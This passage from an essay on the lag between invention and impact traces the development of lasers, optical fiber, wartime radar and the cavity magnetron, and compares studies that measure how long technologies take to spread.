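| 1965 | Western Electric drills holes in diamond dies for making wire | One manufacturing process |
| 1969 | Scientists bounce a beam off a reflector on the Moon | One experiment |
| June 1974 | A supermarket in Ohio scans a barcode | One store |

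Lasers therefore did have uses, contrary to the joke, but early sales were small. The electronics company RCA began selling small semiconductor lasers in 1969, and Ettenberg's *Advent of Continuous-Wave Room-Temperature Operation of Diode Lasers* describes this as a minuscule business for a company of its size. The first type to go into production was used as a proximity sensor in the Sidewinder missile.

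An inventor's failure to foresee a use does not necessarily delay it. Townes said in 2009 that medical uses had not occurred to him, according to the University of Southern California's *Nobel Laureate Charles Townes Keynotes EE Department Jack Munushian Lecture* (2009). Yet doctors first treated a patient with a laser about 19 months after Maiman's demonstration. Eye surgeons were already using intense lamps to seal damaged retinas, so they could see what a better light source would do. Barcode scanning took longer, partly because grocers had to agree on a common code, manufacturers had to print it on packages, and stores had to connect their registers to computers.

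### Bell's patent lawyers

The best-known story about the laser's unforeseen uses comes from Townes, who was a consultant to Bell Labs. Rosenberg quotes Townes recalling in 1968 that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent the invention because "optical waves had never been of any importance to communications." Rosenberg partly excuses the lawyers, since a telephone company had little use for a laser without optical fiber, and the fiber of the time was much too poor.

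If they did refuse, they soon changed their minds. Bell applied for the patent in July 1958, almost two years before anyone had a working laser, and Patent Yogi gives its title as "Masers and maser communications system." Nelson and his coauthors write that Bell was interested in lasers from the start because it hoped to send far more information on a beam of light. In 1960 Bell researchers sent laser pulses 25 miles between two hills in New Jersey, and the company made communications the theme of its October press conference. Nelson and his coauthors were loyal former employees writing 50 years later, but the patent and the press release date from the time.

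Engineers hoped to use lasers for communication because a wave with a higher frequency can carry more information, and light has about 100,000 times the frequency of the microwaves that telephone companies were then using. To do this, they needed a small, efficient laser that could run continuously, as well as a path for the light.

### A laser that could stay on

The ruby laser produced only flashes. The first gas laser, which Bell Labs demonstrated in December 1960, ran continuously but was bulky and inefficient. In the fall of 1962 four American laboratories made lasers from tiny semiconductor crystals within about five weeks of one another. In these lasers, an electric current produces light as it crosses a junction between n-type and p-type material. All four lasers needed cooling to −196°C and ran in pulses of 100 billionths of a second, about 100 times a second, so they were on for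 only one hundred-thousandth of the time.

In *Semiconductor Diode Lasers*, Nathan, who led one of the four papers, reports that such a laser needed nearly 100,000 amperes per square centimeter at room temperature. For a chip 0.4 millimeters long and 0.1 millimeters wide, that is about 40 amperes, far too much for such a small crystal to carry continuously.

Much of the light spread into parts of the crystal that absorbed it. In 1963 the physicist Herbert Kroemer proposed sandwiching the light-producing layer between two layers of a different semiconductor, which would keep the light in the middle. In an interview on the Nobel Prize's *Herbert Kroemer* page, he says his superiors would not let him work on the idea because they thought it would never have applications.

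The sandwich also needed two semiconductors with nearly the same spacing between atoms, or the layers would not grow as a single crystal. In 1967 two IBM researchers working on solar cells grew a suitable pair, gallium arsenide and aluminum gallium arsenide. In 1968 Zhores Alferov's group in Leningrad used these materials to make a laser with the full sandwich. It needed 4,300 amperes per square centimeter. By 1970 Bell Labs had reduced this to 1,600, or 0.64 amperes for the same chip. Both groups ran lasers continuously at room temperature that year.

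Ettenberg, who worked on these lasers at RCA, recalls that the first ones lasted only minutes. Protective coatings and crystals with fewer defects eventually raised the median life to more than a million hours. That figure must be a projection, since a million hours is 114 years.

### Glass clear enough to carry light

Finding a path for the beam was harder. Charles Kao, an engineer at Standard Telecommunication Laboratories in England, describes the early attempts in his Nobel lecture, *Sand from Centuries Past* (2009). In open air, a laser beam wandered by several times its own width. Lenses every 100 meters could not hold it in place, even on still nights. Most telephone engineers expected the next long-distance system to send microwaves through hollow metal pipes.

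Doctors already used bundles of glass fibers to see inside the body, but those fibers were no more than a few meters long. Engineers measure the loss of light in decibels (dB):

share of light remaining = 10^(−decibels ÷ 10)

Every 10 decibels of loss therefore cuts the light to a tenth, so 20 decibels leaves 1 percent. Light falls to that level after one kilometer in fiber that loses 20 decibels per kilometer, and after 100 kilometers in fiber that loses 0.2.

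| Glass | Loss, in dB per km | Distance at which 1% of the light remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber bundles of the mid-1960s | 1,000 | 20 meters |
| Clearest glass in 1966, according to Kao | 200 | 100 meters |
| Kao's target, 1966 | 20 | 1 km |
| Corning's first low-loss fiber, 1970 | 17 | 1.2 km |
| Corning's improved fiber, 1972 | 4 | 5 km |
| Nippon Telegraph and Telephone's fiber, 1978 | 0.2 | 100 km |

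Keck, in *Through a glass brightly*, gives a loss of about 1,000 decibels per kilometer for even the best solid optical glass of 1966, five times Kao's figure. To meet the target, a kilometer of glass would have had to transmit 10⁹⁸ times as much light as that.

Kao and his colleague George Hockham argued in July 1966 that the target was realistic. The loss came mainly from impurities, especially iron. They calculated that glass with about one part per million of iron would lose about 20 decibels per kilometer. The glass itself might lose as little as one decibel per kilometer. Semiconductor makers had already reached much higher purity in other materials.

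Nobody had needed to know exactly how clear glass could be, because ordinary glass was clear enough for windows. Clarity was also hard to measure. Kao's samples were about 20 centimeters long, and over that length, glass that loses 20 decibels per kilometer absorbs less than 0.1 percent of the light. A speck of dirt or a poorly polished end could cause a larger loss. His group built better instruments, and by 1969 they had found a commercial fused silica that lost only about 5 decibels per kilometer. So manufacturers were already making glass that was clear enough, but nobody had yet turned it into a fiber that could guide light over a long distance.

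Corning, an American glass company, did so after the British Post Office's research laboratory, which had taken up Kao's idea, asked it for help in 1966. Most groups tried to purify ordinary optical glass. Robert Maurer of Corning instead started with fused silica, partly because nobody else was working on it, as Hecht explains in *The Breakthrough Birth of Low-Loss Fiber Optics*. The company had known since the 1930s how to make very pure silica by burning a vapor, which left the impurities behind. It had used the material in cookware and missile nose cones.

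A fiber guides light only if its core bends light more strongly than the glass around it, so Maurer's team added titanium to the core's silica. They used a laboratory vacuum cleaner to draw the powdered core glass through a tube of pure silica. On August 7, 1970, Donald Keck measured a loss of 17 decibels per kilometer in a 29-meter piece of the fiber.

That fiber was too brittle to use. The titanium absorbed light unless the team baked the fiber afterward, and baking weakened it. In June 1972 they replaced titanium with germanium, which needed no baking. The new fiber was stronger and lost only 4 decibels per kilometer.

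### From field trials to the Atlantic

The laser and the fiber each became more valuable as the other improved. Ettenberg writes that telephone companies intensified their work on lasers after Corning's result. But the first fiber links did not strictly need lasers, and low-loss fiber was harder to do without. In the early 1970s Bell planned to use light-emitting diodes, which are simpler than lasers, with wider fibers that were easier to get light into.

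Telephone companies began field trials of optical fiber in the mid-1970s. In 1977 the American company GTE sent commercial traffic through Corning fiber in Long Beach, California, according to History of Information's *Corning Introduces Optical Fibers, Enabling the Internet Backbone*. British engineers tested a link between Hitchin and Stevenage the same year. These systems had little effect on telephone service as a whole, and Rosenberg notes that a good 1981 book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss fiber. Corning did not make a profit on fiber until 16 years after demonstrating it in 1970.

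The first transatlantic fiber cable opened in 1988 and could carry 40,000 calls at once, about ten times the roughly 4,000 carried by the last transatlantic copper cable, from 1983. Rosenberg compares it with the best cable of 1966, which carried 138, so that comparison also includes later improvements in copper cables. By the early 1990s new fiber cables could carry almost 1.5 million calls.

Long cables still needed equipment every few dozen kilometers to turn the fading light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light. In 1987, groups at the University of Southampton and Bell Labs demonstrated amplifiers that avoided this step. They added the element erbium to a length of fiber and powered it with another laser, so that a passing signal grew by stimulated emission. One amplifier can strengthen many wavelengths at once, so operators could add channels to a fiber without adding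 separate electronics for each one at every stop. Kao estimates that the capacity of a single fiber grew a millionfold between the first systems and his 2009 lecture, or about one doubling every 20 months.

The laser's effect on communications became large in the late 1980s and the 1990s. By 2000 the world had more than 300 million kilometers of optical fiber, and fiber carried virtually all American long-distance calls, according to Lightwave's *Optical fiber spans 30 years*. If we measure the lag up to the 1988 cable, it was 28 years from Maiman's laser and 18 years from the continuous room-temperature laser and low-loss fiber, which both arrived in 1970.

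### Unforeseen uses and missing parts

Throughout this period, communications engineers knew what they wanted to do with lasers, and from 1962 they knew that semiconductor lasers would need to run continuously without cooling. But until 1966 they knew only that light needed a protected path, and they spent years on lenses and pipes that did not work. Kao and Hockham gave them a numerical target that a customer could ask a glass company to meet, and a small team at Corning met it in four years. Many experts remained skeptical of fiber, and Bell Labs did not start a fiber research program until 1969, so not everyone knew which part was missing.

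In 1960 nobody could have set a similar target for barcode scanners or compact discs, because hardly anyone was thinking of such products. The useful step then was to get lasers to people outside physics with their own problems to solve, such as eye surgeons.

An unforeseen use can give companies a reason to develop a missing part. By 1969 RCA was working on semiconductor lasers partly because it wanted to record and play optical discs. Compact disc players, which went on sale in 1982, used small, long-lived lasers of the kind that telephone companies had also helped develop.

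## Early radar: building the equipment and the network together

Physicists ran their postwar microwave experiments with equipment left over from radar, which detects distant objects by their radio echoes. The idea dates from at least 1904, when the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device for detecting ships. No country had a working radar network until the late 1930s, but Britain took only four and a half years to get from a field test to a chain of coastal stations.

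### Timing an echo

A radar sends out a short pulse of radio waves and measures how long the echo takes to return. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond, or millionth of a second, and the pulse has to go out and back, so:

distance in meters = 150 × delay in microseconds

An echo that arrives after 200 microseconds comes from an object 30 kilometers away.

The pulse spreads out as it travels, so the power reaching an aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return, which gives:

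received power ∝ transmitted power ÷ distance⁴

Doubling a radar's range takes 16 times the power. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the first British work, recalls that the planners expected an echo to return only about a billionth of a billionth of the transmitted energy (Watson-Watt (1945), in *British Radar in WW2*).

Sending short pulses made high power practical because the average output stayed low. The transmitters in Britain's coastal stations eventually reached 800 kilowatts, but only for about 10 microseconds at a time, 25 times a second. Their average output was 200 watts, according to *The Story of Radar*, a 1945 booklet by Metropolitan-Vickers, which made the transmitters. The silence after each pulse also let the receiver pick up faint echoes that a continuous signal would have drowned out. The first transmitters had produced 200 kilowatts, and by the formula, quadrupling this would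 have increased the range by only 41 percent.

### From Hülsmeyer to the 1930s

Hülsmeyer's device could detect a ship but could not directly measure its distance, and he found no buyers. In 1904 he had no vacuum tubes to amplify a weak echo, no transmitter that could send strong, brief pulses, and no display fast enough to time their return.

Other people developed these parts over the next three decades, mostly for other purposes. Broadcasters needed powerful transmitters and sensitive receivers. In the mid-1920s the American physicists Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve timed pulses that bounced off the upper atmosphere. Television companies improved the cathode-ray tube, in which a beam of electrons makes a bright spot on a screen. In a radar, the spot crosses the screen at a known speed and jumps when an echo arrives, so its position at the jump gives the distance to the object.

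People also kept noticing the effect that radar would use. In 1922 US Navy researchers found that a passing ship disturbed their radio signals, and in 1932 British Post Office engineers reported that aircraft did the same. Two researchers at a British army laboratory worked on a pulsed detection system in 1931, but the War Office wasn't interested.

Watson-Watt writes that all the elements of a radio warning system were available "well before 1934," and that others who thought of it had apparently rejected it as impractical. He had a reason to stress the wisdom of the people who backed him, but what happened next supports his account. In January 1935 an Air Ministry official asked him whether a radio "death ray" could stop bombers. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it could not, but he remembered the Post Office report and suggested using radio to detect the bombers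 instead.

On February 26, 1935, the two men tested the idea near Daventry with existing equipment. A bomber flew through the beam of a BBC short-wave transmitter, and a receiver built for studying the upper atmosphere detected it 8 miles away (Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft*). The test did not use pulses, so it could not measure distance. Work on a pulsed station began on May 13, and on July 24 the station tracked an aircraft out to 34 miles.

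Such quick progress suggests that in the early 1930s radar lacked a customer more than it lacked parts. In 1904 it had lacked both.

### Building Chain Home

The Air Ministry now wanted a line of stations along the coast, later called Chain Home. *The Chain Home radar system* (Neale, 1985) describes the program as having the highest priority and almost unlimited money. Watson-Watt's team built its early transmitters by hand. It made only five of one type, four of which went into the stations of 1937 and 1938 (Science Museum Group, *Early ground radar transmitter, type TF3, and five valves, made at Bawdsey*). The ministry placed its first contracts with industry in early 1937 and authorized 20 stations that July. When war began in September 1939, the stations on the south and east coasts could detect aircraft at 15,000 feet from about 150 miles away, according to *The Invention of the Cavity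 Magnetron and its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001).

The engineers saved time by accepting a crude design. They used wavelengths of 10 to 13 meters, partly because existing equipment could produce enough power at that range. Waves this long needed masts 350 feet high, and the station sent radio waves across a wide sector of sky, like a floodlight. Watson-Watt maintains that they would have chosen floodlighting anyway, since they wanted to watch the whole coast at once.

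The long waves gave very weak echoes from low-flying aircraft. By Watson-Watt's rule, their strength varies inversely with the square of the wavelength, so cutting the wavelength from 12 meters to 1.5 makes the echoes 64 times as strong. In the first months of the war, the RAF added 1.5-meter stations based on equipment that had existed only as a single laboratory model.

Radio and television companies supplied much of what the program needed:

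- Metropolitan-Vickers made the Chain Home transmitters. The Air Ministry chose it largely because it already built high-power tubes for communications, as Marconi Radar History's *Metropolitan Vickers* explains.
- Cossor, a maker of radios and televisions, built the receivers.
- Pye adapted a television receiver circuit for airborne radar and supplied more than 12,000 receiving units, according to memoirs cited in Pye Museum's *The Story of Pye*.

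Experienced manufacturers could move quickly. Metropolitan-Vickers reports that it got a contract for a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns in February 1939, produced a prototype in August and had finished more than 400 sets by November. Secrecy made the work harder. At first only one man at Metropolitan-Vickers and one at Cossor knew what the whole Chain Home system did, while their colleagues knew only about the transmitter or the receiver. Some materials were also new, such as the polythene that insulated cables carrying very high frequencies.

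### From an echo to a position on the map

A station's operator read an aircraft's distance from the screen, then turned a coil until the echo disappeared, which gave the direction. To find the altitude, the operator compared the echo's strength in two aerials at different heights. Uneven ground distorted the height readings, so the RAF flew aircraft past each station to measure the errors. An electrical calculator, which operators called the "fruit machine," applied the corrections and converted distance and direction into a map reference.

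Operators telephoned these figures to a filter room, where staff compared overlapping reports from neighboring stations and plotted a single track for each formation. Staff in other rooms received the tracks by telephone and directed fighters by radio. If a report took five minutes to reach a pilot, a bomber flying at 240 miles an hour would have moved 20 miles. The RAF developed this reporting system after trials in which information had reached the fighters too late.

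The operators' skill also mattered. With practice, they could use the flicker of the echoes to estimate the size of a formation of up to 100 or 150 aircraft to within about 10 percent. Friendly aircraft carried a small radio set that answered each radar pulse with a coded signal, so operators could tell them from enemy aircraft.

The United States had early-warning radar in 1941 but had not integrated it with a system for identifying aircraft, according to Technology's Stories. American radar tracked the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor that December, but without such a system, the officer who took the report assumed they were American bombers, and the warning was useless.

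### Why radar needed shorter waves

Night fighters needed radar small enough to carry. On the early 1.5-meter sets, echoes from the ground hid any bomber farther away than the fighter's altitude, so at 10,000 feet its radar could detect bombers less than two miles away. A narrow beam would avoid most of the ground, but beam width depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. A one-meter dish produces a beam about 7 degrees wide at 10 centimeters, but at 1.5 meters the dish would have to be 15 meters wide for the same beam.

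Nobody had a strong enough source of 10-centimeter waves. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) describes American experiments in 1934 with a tube that produced about 2.5 watts at 9 centimeters. The equipment detected a ship half a mile away, but by 1936 the US Army's researchers had turned to longer waves. Because radar range grows with the fourth root of transmitter power, a 10-kilowatt source would have increased that range eightfold, to four miles.

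### The cavity magnetron

The tube that solved the problem, the cavity magnetron, has a heated cathode in the middle of a copper block. A ring of round cavities surrounds the cathode, and each cavity opens toward it through a narrow slot. Fisk, Hagstrum and Hartman (1946), in *The Magnetron as a Generator of Centimeter Waves*, explain how it works:

1. A high voltage pulls electrons from the cathode toward the block, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle the cathode.
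2. As they pass the slots, they set up electrical oscillations in the cavities, much as air blown across the mouth of a bottle makes it hum. The size and shape of the cavities determine the wavelength.
3. The oscillations gather the electrons into rotating spokes, which sweep past the slots in step with the oscillations and give up more energy to them.
4. A wire loop in one of the cavities carries the power out.

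In 1939 the physicist Mark Oliphant, whose group at the University of Birmingham had a contract from the British Admiralty, called for a tube that could produce about one kilowatt at a wavelength of 10 centimeters. Most of the group worked on a tube called the klystron. John Randall and Henry Boot, who had little to do at the time, worked out the basic design of a different tube, their magnetron, in one afternoon that November. On February 21, 1940, it produced 400 watts.

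That device had wax seals and needed a vacuum pump and a large electromagnet. The Admiralty hired the General Electric Company (GEC) of London, which was separate from the American company, to turn it into something an aircraft could carry.

| Date in 1940 | Version | Output | Magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Birmingham laboratory model | 400 watts, continuous | Large electromagnet |
| June | GEC's first sealed tube | About 500 watts | 50 pounds |
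| July | GEC's second design | 5 kilowatts, in pulses | 6 pounds |
| August | GEC's tube number 12 | 10 kilowatts, in pulses | 6 pounds |

Eric Megaw, who led the GEC work, had studied magnetrons for years. Megaw (1946), in *The High-Power Pulsed Magnetron*, recalls that engineers before the war wrongly believed that a large cathode would make a magnetron less efficient. They also saw little use for more than four anode segments. Both beliefs discouraged them from trying the combination that worked. In May 1940 a French engineer, Maurice Ponte, brought GEC a magnetron with a large oxide-coated cathode, which could supply far more current. Megaw combined this type of cathode with the Birmingham cavities. He also replaced the wax with gold seals, at the suggestion of Robert Le Rossignol, who had helped Haber build his ammonia apparatus three decades earlier.

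### Copying tube number 12

Britain was short of factories, so in the late summer of 1940 it sent a delegation under Henry Tizard, a government science adviser, to trade its military secrets for American and Canadian help. The Tizard Mission took tube number 12. When Bell Labs tested the tube on October 6, it produced about five times as much power as the lab's best radar tubes, at four times the frequency.

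Bell's engineers then X-rayed the magnetron and found eight cavities, although the British drawings showed six. Megaw explained by telephone that he had forgotten to update the drawings. Bell had a contract for 30 copies and had delivered five by December 2, eight weeks after the test. Its engineers knew this kind of work well. Arthur Samuel, one of those who met the British visitors, had applied for a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934.

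Two British companies made 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941. Redhead cites an estimate that at least six American companies and one Canadian company had made well over a million by the end of the war. Grant (2024), in *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar*, reports that about 250,000 were delivered for British use by 1945.

The five copies from Bell went to the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which the Americans set up in response to the British magnetron. Its staff helped develop more than 100 radar systems and sometimes built the first sets themselves, so that users did not have to wait for a factory. Twelve American bombers flew to England in late 1943 with bombing radars that the laboratory had made by hand. The first bomber with a factory-made set followed in January 1944.

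### Why the sets took longer than the tube

Besides a magnetron, a centimeter-wave radar needed a sensitive receiver, a circuit to drive the magnetron with high-voltage pulses, an aerial that could sweep its narrow beam around, and a display. Robert Sutton, at an Admiralty laboratory, had a suitable tube for the receiver by July 1940, but the other parts took longer. On ships, the aerial also had to stay level as the deck rolled, and the mechanism for this struck people at first as "a fantastic mechanical contraption," according to Metropolitan-Vickers.

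| Centimeter-wave set | Stage reached | Time since February 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| British naval radar for finding submarines | Sea trials, March 1941 | 13 months |
| British night-fighter radar | In service, early 1942 | About 2 years |
| H2S, a British ground-mapping radar for bombers | In service, early 1943 | About 3 years |
| SCR-584, an American radar for aiming guns | First production sets still in tests, August 1943 | 3½ years |

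The magnetron also needed more work. Early magnetrons could jump from one frequency to another because their cavities could oscillate together in several patterns. In September 1941 James Sayers at Birmingham made magnetrons with metal straps connecting alternate segments, which favored a single pattern. In one comparison, the straps raised efficiency from 12 to 55 percent. Oliphant, who was in the United States at the time, passed on the news, and American and Canadian manufacturers adopted the change at once.

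The H2S radar shows how quickly production could grow once a design was ready. Several companies developed its eight separate units between March and December 1942 while also making the first 50 sets. By the end of April 1944 they had made 3,700, so the total had doubled about every 11 weeks.

Early radar sets were so scarce that the services competed for them. In November 1942 the government diverted some H2S sets from bombers to aircraft hunting submarines. Watson-Watt attributes the end of the submarine threat between March and June 1943 to between 50 and 100 centimeter-wave sets on aircraft, together with radar on ships. His explanation leaves out codebreaking and the growing number of long-range aircraft, but it suggests that a small number of sets could matter well before mass production.

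### Why the second lag was short

Thirty-five years passed between Hülsmeyer's patent and the Chain Home network of 1939, but only 13 months between the first output from Randall and Boot's magnetron and a naval radar at sea. The war helped, but the magnetron also had advantages that Hülsmeyer's device lacked. The armed forces already used radar and did not need to be persuaded that it was useful. They also knew that they wanted shorter waves, so Oliphant could give his group a numerical target. Engineers already knew how to make pulses, time echoes and display them, though they still had to redesign much of the equipment for centimeter waves.

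Companies had also developed many of the necessary skills before the war while serving other customers, just as Pfizer had learned from making citric acid skills it later used to produce penicillin. GEC and Bell Labs both had experienced tube designers, and much of the magnetron research of the 1930s had been aimed at communications.

The 13-month lag partly reflects the choice of starting date. The lag to the naval radar was about seven years if counted from Samuel's 1934 patent application. Soviet researchers had built a 300-watt cavity magnetron by 1937, and a Japanese company had a 500-watt one by 1939. In 1941 the Japanese company produced an all-metal prototype with a permanent magnet, much like the British design. But according to Redhead, Japan never made it in quantity, because it lacked the magnet material and the factories.

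## How long the lag has been across many technologies

In the seven well-known cases, the lag ranged from 13 months for the first naval radar with a cavity magnetron to 28 years from the first laser to the first transatlantic fiber cable. Seven such cases cannot show how long inventions usually take to matter, but several groups of researchers have applied one rule to a whole list of technologies. Their average lags range from about 20 years to almost 50, largely because they measure between different pairs of the five dates described at the start.

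### What the researchers timed

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied 16 technologies, from the steam engine to the compact fluorescent bulb. They timed the "formative phase," in which firms experiment with designs and a first market takes shape. They measured it from when a manufacturer begins selling a series of products instead of a single one to when the technology reaches 2.5 percent of its potential market. The average was 22 years, or 18 without the stationary steam engine, which took the longest at 85 years. The shortest was 4 years, for a method of refining oil.

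Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, measured a longer period for 13 energy technologies and consumer products. It ran from the first laboratory test until the number in use, or the installed capacity for power stations, reached 20 percent of its peak. The median was 32 years. The median was 18 years for both the stage before the first commercial sale and the stage after it, so much of the wait came before anyone could buy the product.

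In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated how long inventions took to reach different countries, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries. Records rarely give the year a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from how growth in use changed over time. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is slowing sharply probably started recently. They estimate that steam and motor ships, which they date to a 1788 patent, arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. They discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because the technology appeared to have arrived more than ten years before its invention.

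Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this approach to newer technologies, such as solar power and mobile networks.

| Study | Sample | Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bento and Wilson | 16 energy technologies | First series of commercial products | 2.5% of potential market | Mean 22, median 20 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | First laboratory test | 20% of peak use | Median 32 |
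| Comin and Hobijn | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | Estimated arrival in each country | Mean 47, median 35 |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 countries | Invention | Estimated arrival in each country | Mean 41, median 36 |

The version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010 gives a mean lag of 45 years. The last two averages count every country separately, so they include the time an invention took to reach poor countries. The first two mostly cover the countries where a technology first found a market.

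### One technology, several lags

The studies' samples also differ, but even for a single technology, the measured lag depends on the definitions used. The table gives lags in years for four technologies that appear in more than one study.

| Technology | Bento and Wilson | Gross and colleagues | Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 23 | 69 | 39 |
| Wind power | 15 | 40 | 23 |
| Mobile phones | 14 | 29 | 14 |
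| Nuclear power | 13 | 39 | Not covered |

For cars, Bento and Wilson measure the lag from Benz's first series in 1888 to 1911. Gross and colleagues measure it from 1885 to 1954, when American households had 53 million vehicles, about a fifth of the 2014 peak. That peak was so high partly because population and income kept growing. By this rule, the car was not yet in widespread use in 1950, though most Americans at the time would have said it was.

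When Bento and Wilson used the earliest reasonable start and the latest reasonable end for each formative phase, the average length rose from 22 years to 75. For wind power, it rose from 15 years to 115, because the start could be dated to a turbine built in 1887 instead of to 1977, when Danish manufacturers started a commercial series.

### What goes with a short lag

Technologies seem to spread sooner when they do an existing job with existing infrastructure. Wind turbines, for example, could feed electricity into existing grids. Bento and Wilson found an average lag of 17 years for such ready substitutes and 31 years for technologies that needed new infrastructure or new habits. But they sorted the technologies by their own judgment, and tested the difference at only 80 percent confidence because the groups were small. The steam engine also accounts for most of the gap, since the other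 five technologies in the slower group average about 20 years.

Gross and colleagues found a similar pattern in consumer products. The median lag was 27 years for products that replaced existing ones, such as flat-screen televisions, and 35.5 years for new kinds of product. There were exceptions, such as cash machines, which were a new kind of product but took only 22 years. Power stations also fit the pattern poorly. A new type of power station produces the same electricity as the old ones, yet the four types in the study had a median lag of 43 years, possibly because existing stations last for decades and their owners seldom need to replace them.

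Bento and Wilson found no support for the idea that large or expensive machines take longest because each trial costs more. Formative phases averaged 22 years for technologies with units above one megawatt and 24 for smaller ones. Three technologies with a high initial cost averaged 42 years and four with a low cost averaged 25, but with only seven cases the difference could easily be chance. Formative phases lasted 13 years for technologies whose units grew most in size, compared with 24 for those whose units hardly grew. Nuclear power and oil refining, which both had wartime support, influenced that result.

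These findings count against the simple view that the lag depends on how hard it is to build something big. But we can learn little from them about the kind of scale-up that delayed ammonia and penicillin. The lag is measured only from the point when a manufacturer can already make a series of products, so it would exclude the years BASF spent dealing with reactors that burst. The size of a unit is also different from the quantity produced. A dose of penicillin is tiny, and the difficulty was in making millions of doses.

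### Electric motors and the layout of factories

Sometimes the missing complement is a new arrangement of existing parts. *Line Shafts and Belts* (Weber, 2003) explains that in a steam-powered factory, one engine on the lowest floor turned a vertical shaft that ran through the building. Overhead shafts and leather belts carried the power to each machine. Long shafts wasted power through friction, so owners stacked several floors around the engine. The position of the shafts also determined where machines could stand and how work moved through the building.

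Factories adopted electric motors in three broad steps:

1. A large motor replaced the steam engine, but the shafts and belts stayed.
2. Several smaller motors each drove a group of machines through a short shaft.
3. Each machine got its own motor, so managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. They no longer needed to stack floors around an engine, and could spread production across a single-story plant.

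The first step was fairly easy but left the old layout in place. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the whole change between 1880 and 1930. He concludes that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machines, but that the more important gain was greater output from the same capital and labor.

Motors were driving factory machinery by about 1883, yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. By 1930 electricity supplied 80 percent of factory power, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) reports. (Rosenberg's figures, given earlier, are shares of factories, not of power.)

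The economic historian Paul David made this case well known in 1990 by comparing the dynamo with the computer, which had also spread widely without an obvious gain in productivity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to a new kind of factory built around electric power. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Such a broad improvement is easier to explain by a change that most factories could make than by separate inventions in each industry.

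Factories faced other obstacles besides layout. *Gains from factory electrification* uses records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Factories that electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those that did not. Incorporated factories and those near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify. The study therefore points to transmission lines and access to finance as missing complements.

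By Bento and Wilson's rule, the formative phase of electric motors in factories would have ended around 1900, when they began to supply more than 2.5 percent of factory power. Productivity surged about two decades later.

### The inventions that are missing

All these studies cover technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues left out failures deliberately, partly because good data on them are scarce. The historian David Edgerton makes the criticism more generally in *Invention*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, where he writes that we have histories of only some of the technologies "which were later successful." The Oxtrike, an improved cycle rickshaw that an Oxford engineer designed for small workshops in poor countries, never spread very far and is an example of what usually goes unrecorded.

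An average lag that leaves out failures is too short to use as a forecast for a new invention. Suppose that 40 of 100 inventions succeed after an average of 32 years, and the other 60 never do. A study of only the successes would correctly report an average of 32 years, but because most of the 100 never succeed, neither the median nor the average wait across all of them is finite.

Nobody knows what share of inventions fail. Edgerton notes that owners have kept 10 percent or fewer of patents in force for their full term, which suggests that most patented inventions were worth little to them. This figure is only a rough guide, because an owner can give up a patent on a valuable invention, as Whittle did with the jet engine.

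A smaller bias in the other direction makes the measured lag longer, because historians look for a technology's earliest forerunner once it succeeds. The missing failures probably also matter less for a technology that already has many paying customers, since many failed inventions never get that far.

### Have lags become shorter?

Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was, on average, 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before digital technology. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that it cannot continue forever.

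The newer data show a similar decline. The averages that Fink and colleagues give for each technology imply a lag of about 55 years for inventions made before 1950 and 17 years for later ones. Their summary gives 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but this does not match their table, where the only two such technologies, 3G and 4G mobile networks, averaged 7 and 2 years.

The decline in lags is probably real but exaggerated. Lags for 3G and 4G are measured from commercial launch, while the lag for solar power is measured from a laboratory cell in 1954. Solar power's average lag is 56 years, longer than the telephone's. The data also end in 2023, so a technology launched in 2009 cannot show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that still lack it are left out. Gross and colleagues also understate the lag for products whose use is still growing. They treat the current level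 of use as the peak, so a product reaches 20 percent of it sooner than it would reach 20 percent of the final peak.

Apart from the steam engine's very slow start, Bento and Wilson saw no clear sign that newer technologies pass through their formative phase faster. Coal power stations took 9 years early in the twentieth century, while compact fluorescent bulbs took 20 years from 1980 and electric bicycles took 35 from 1970. Bento and Wilson also cite studies of consumer products with conflicting findings on whether sales now take off sooner.

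These results are compatible because one group of researchers measured how soon an invention reaches other countries and the other measured how long its first market takes to form. Inventions almost certainly spread between countries faster than they used to, but the evidence that firms now establish new technologies at home more quickly is much weaker.

Early arrival also does not guarantee heavy use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in how much they used each technology widened. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Mobile networks appear to be an exception, with 4G at 135 percent, but their figures count everyone who lives within range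 of a signal, including people who do not own a phone.

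## How far emergencies shorten the lag

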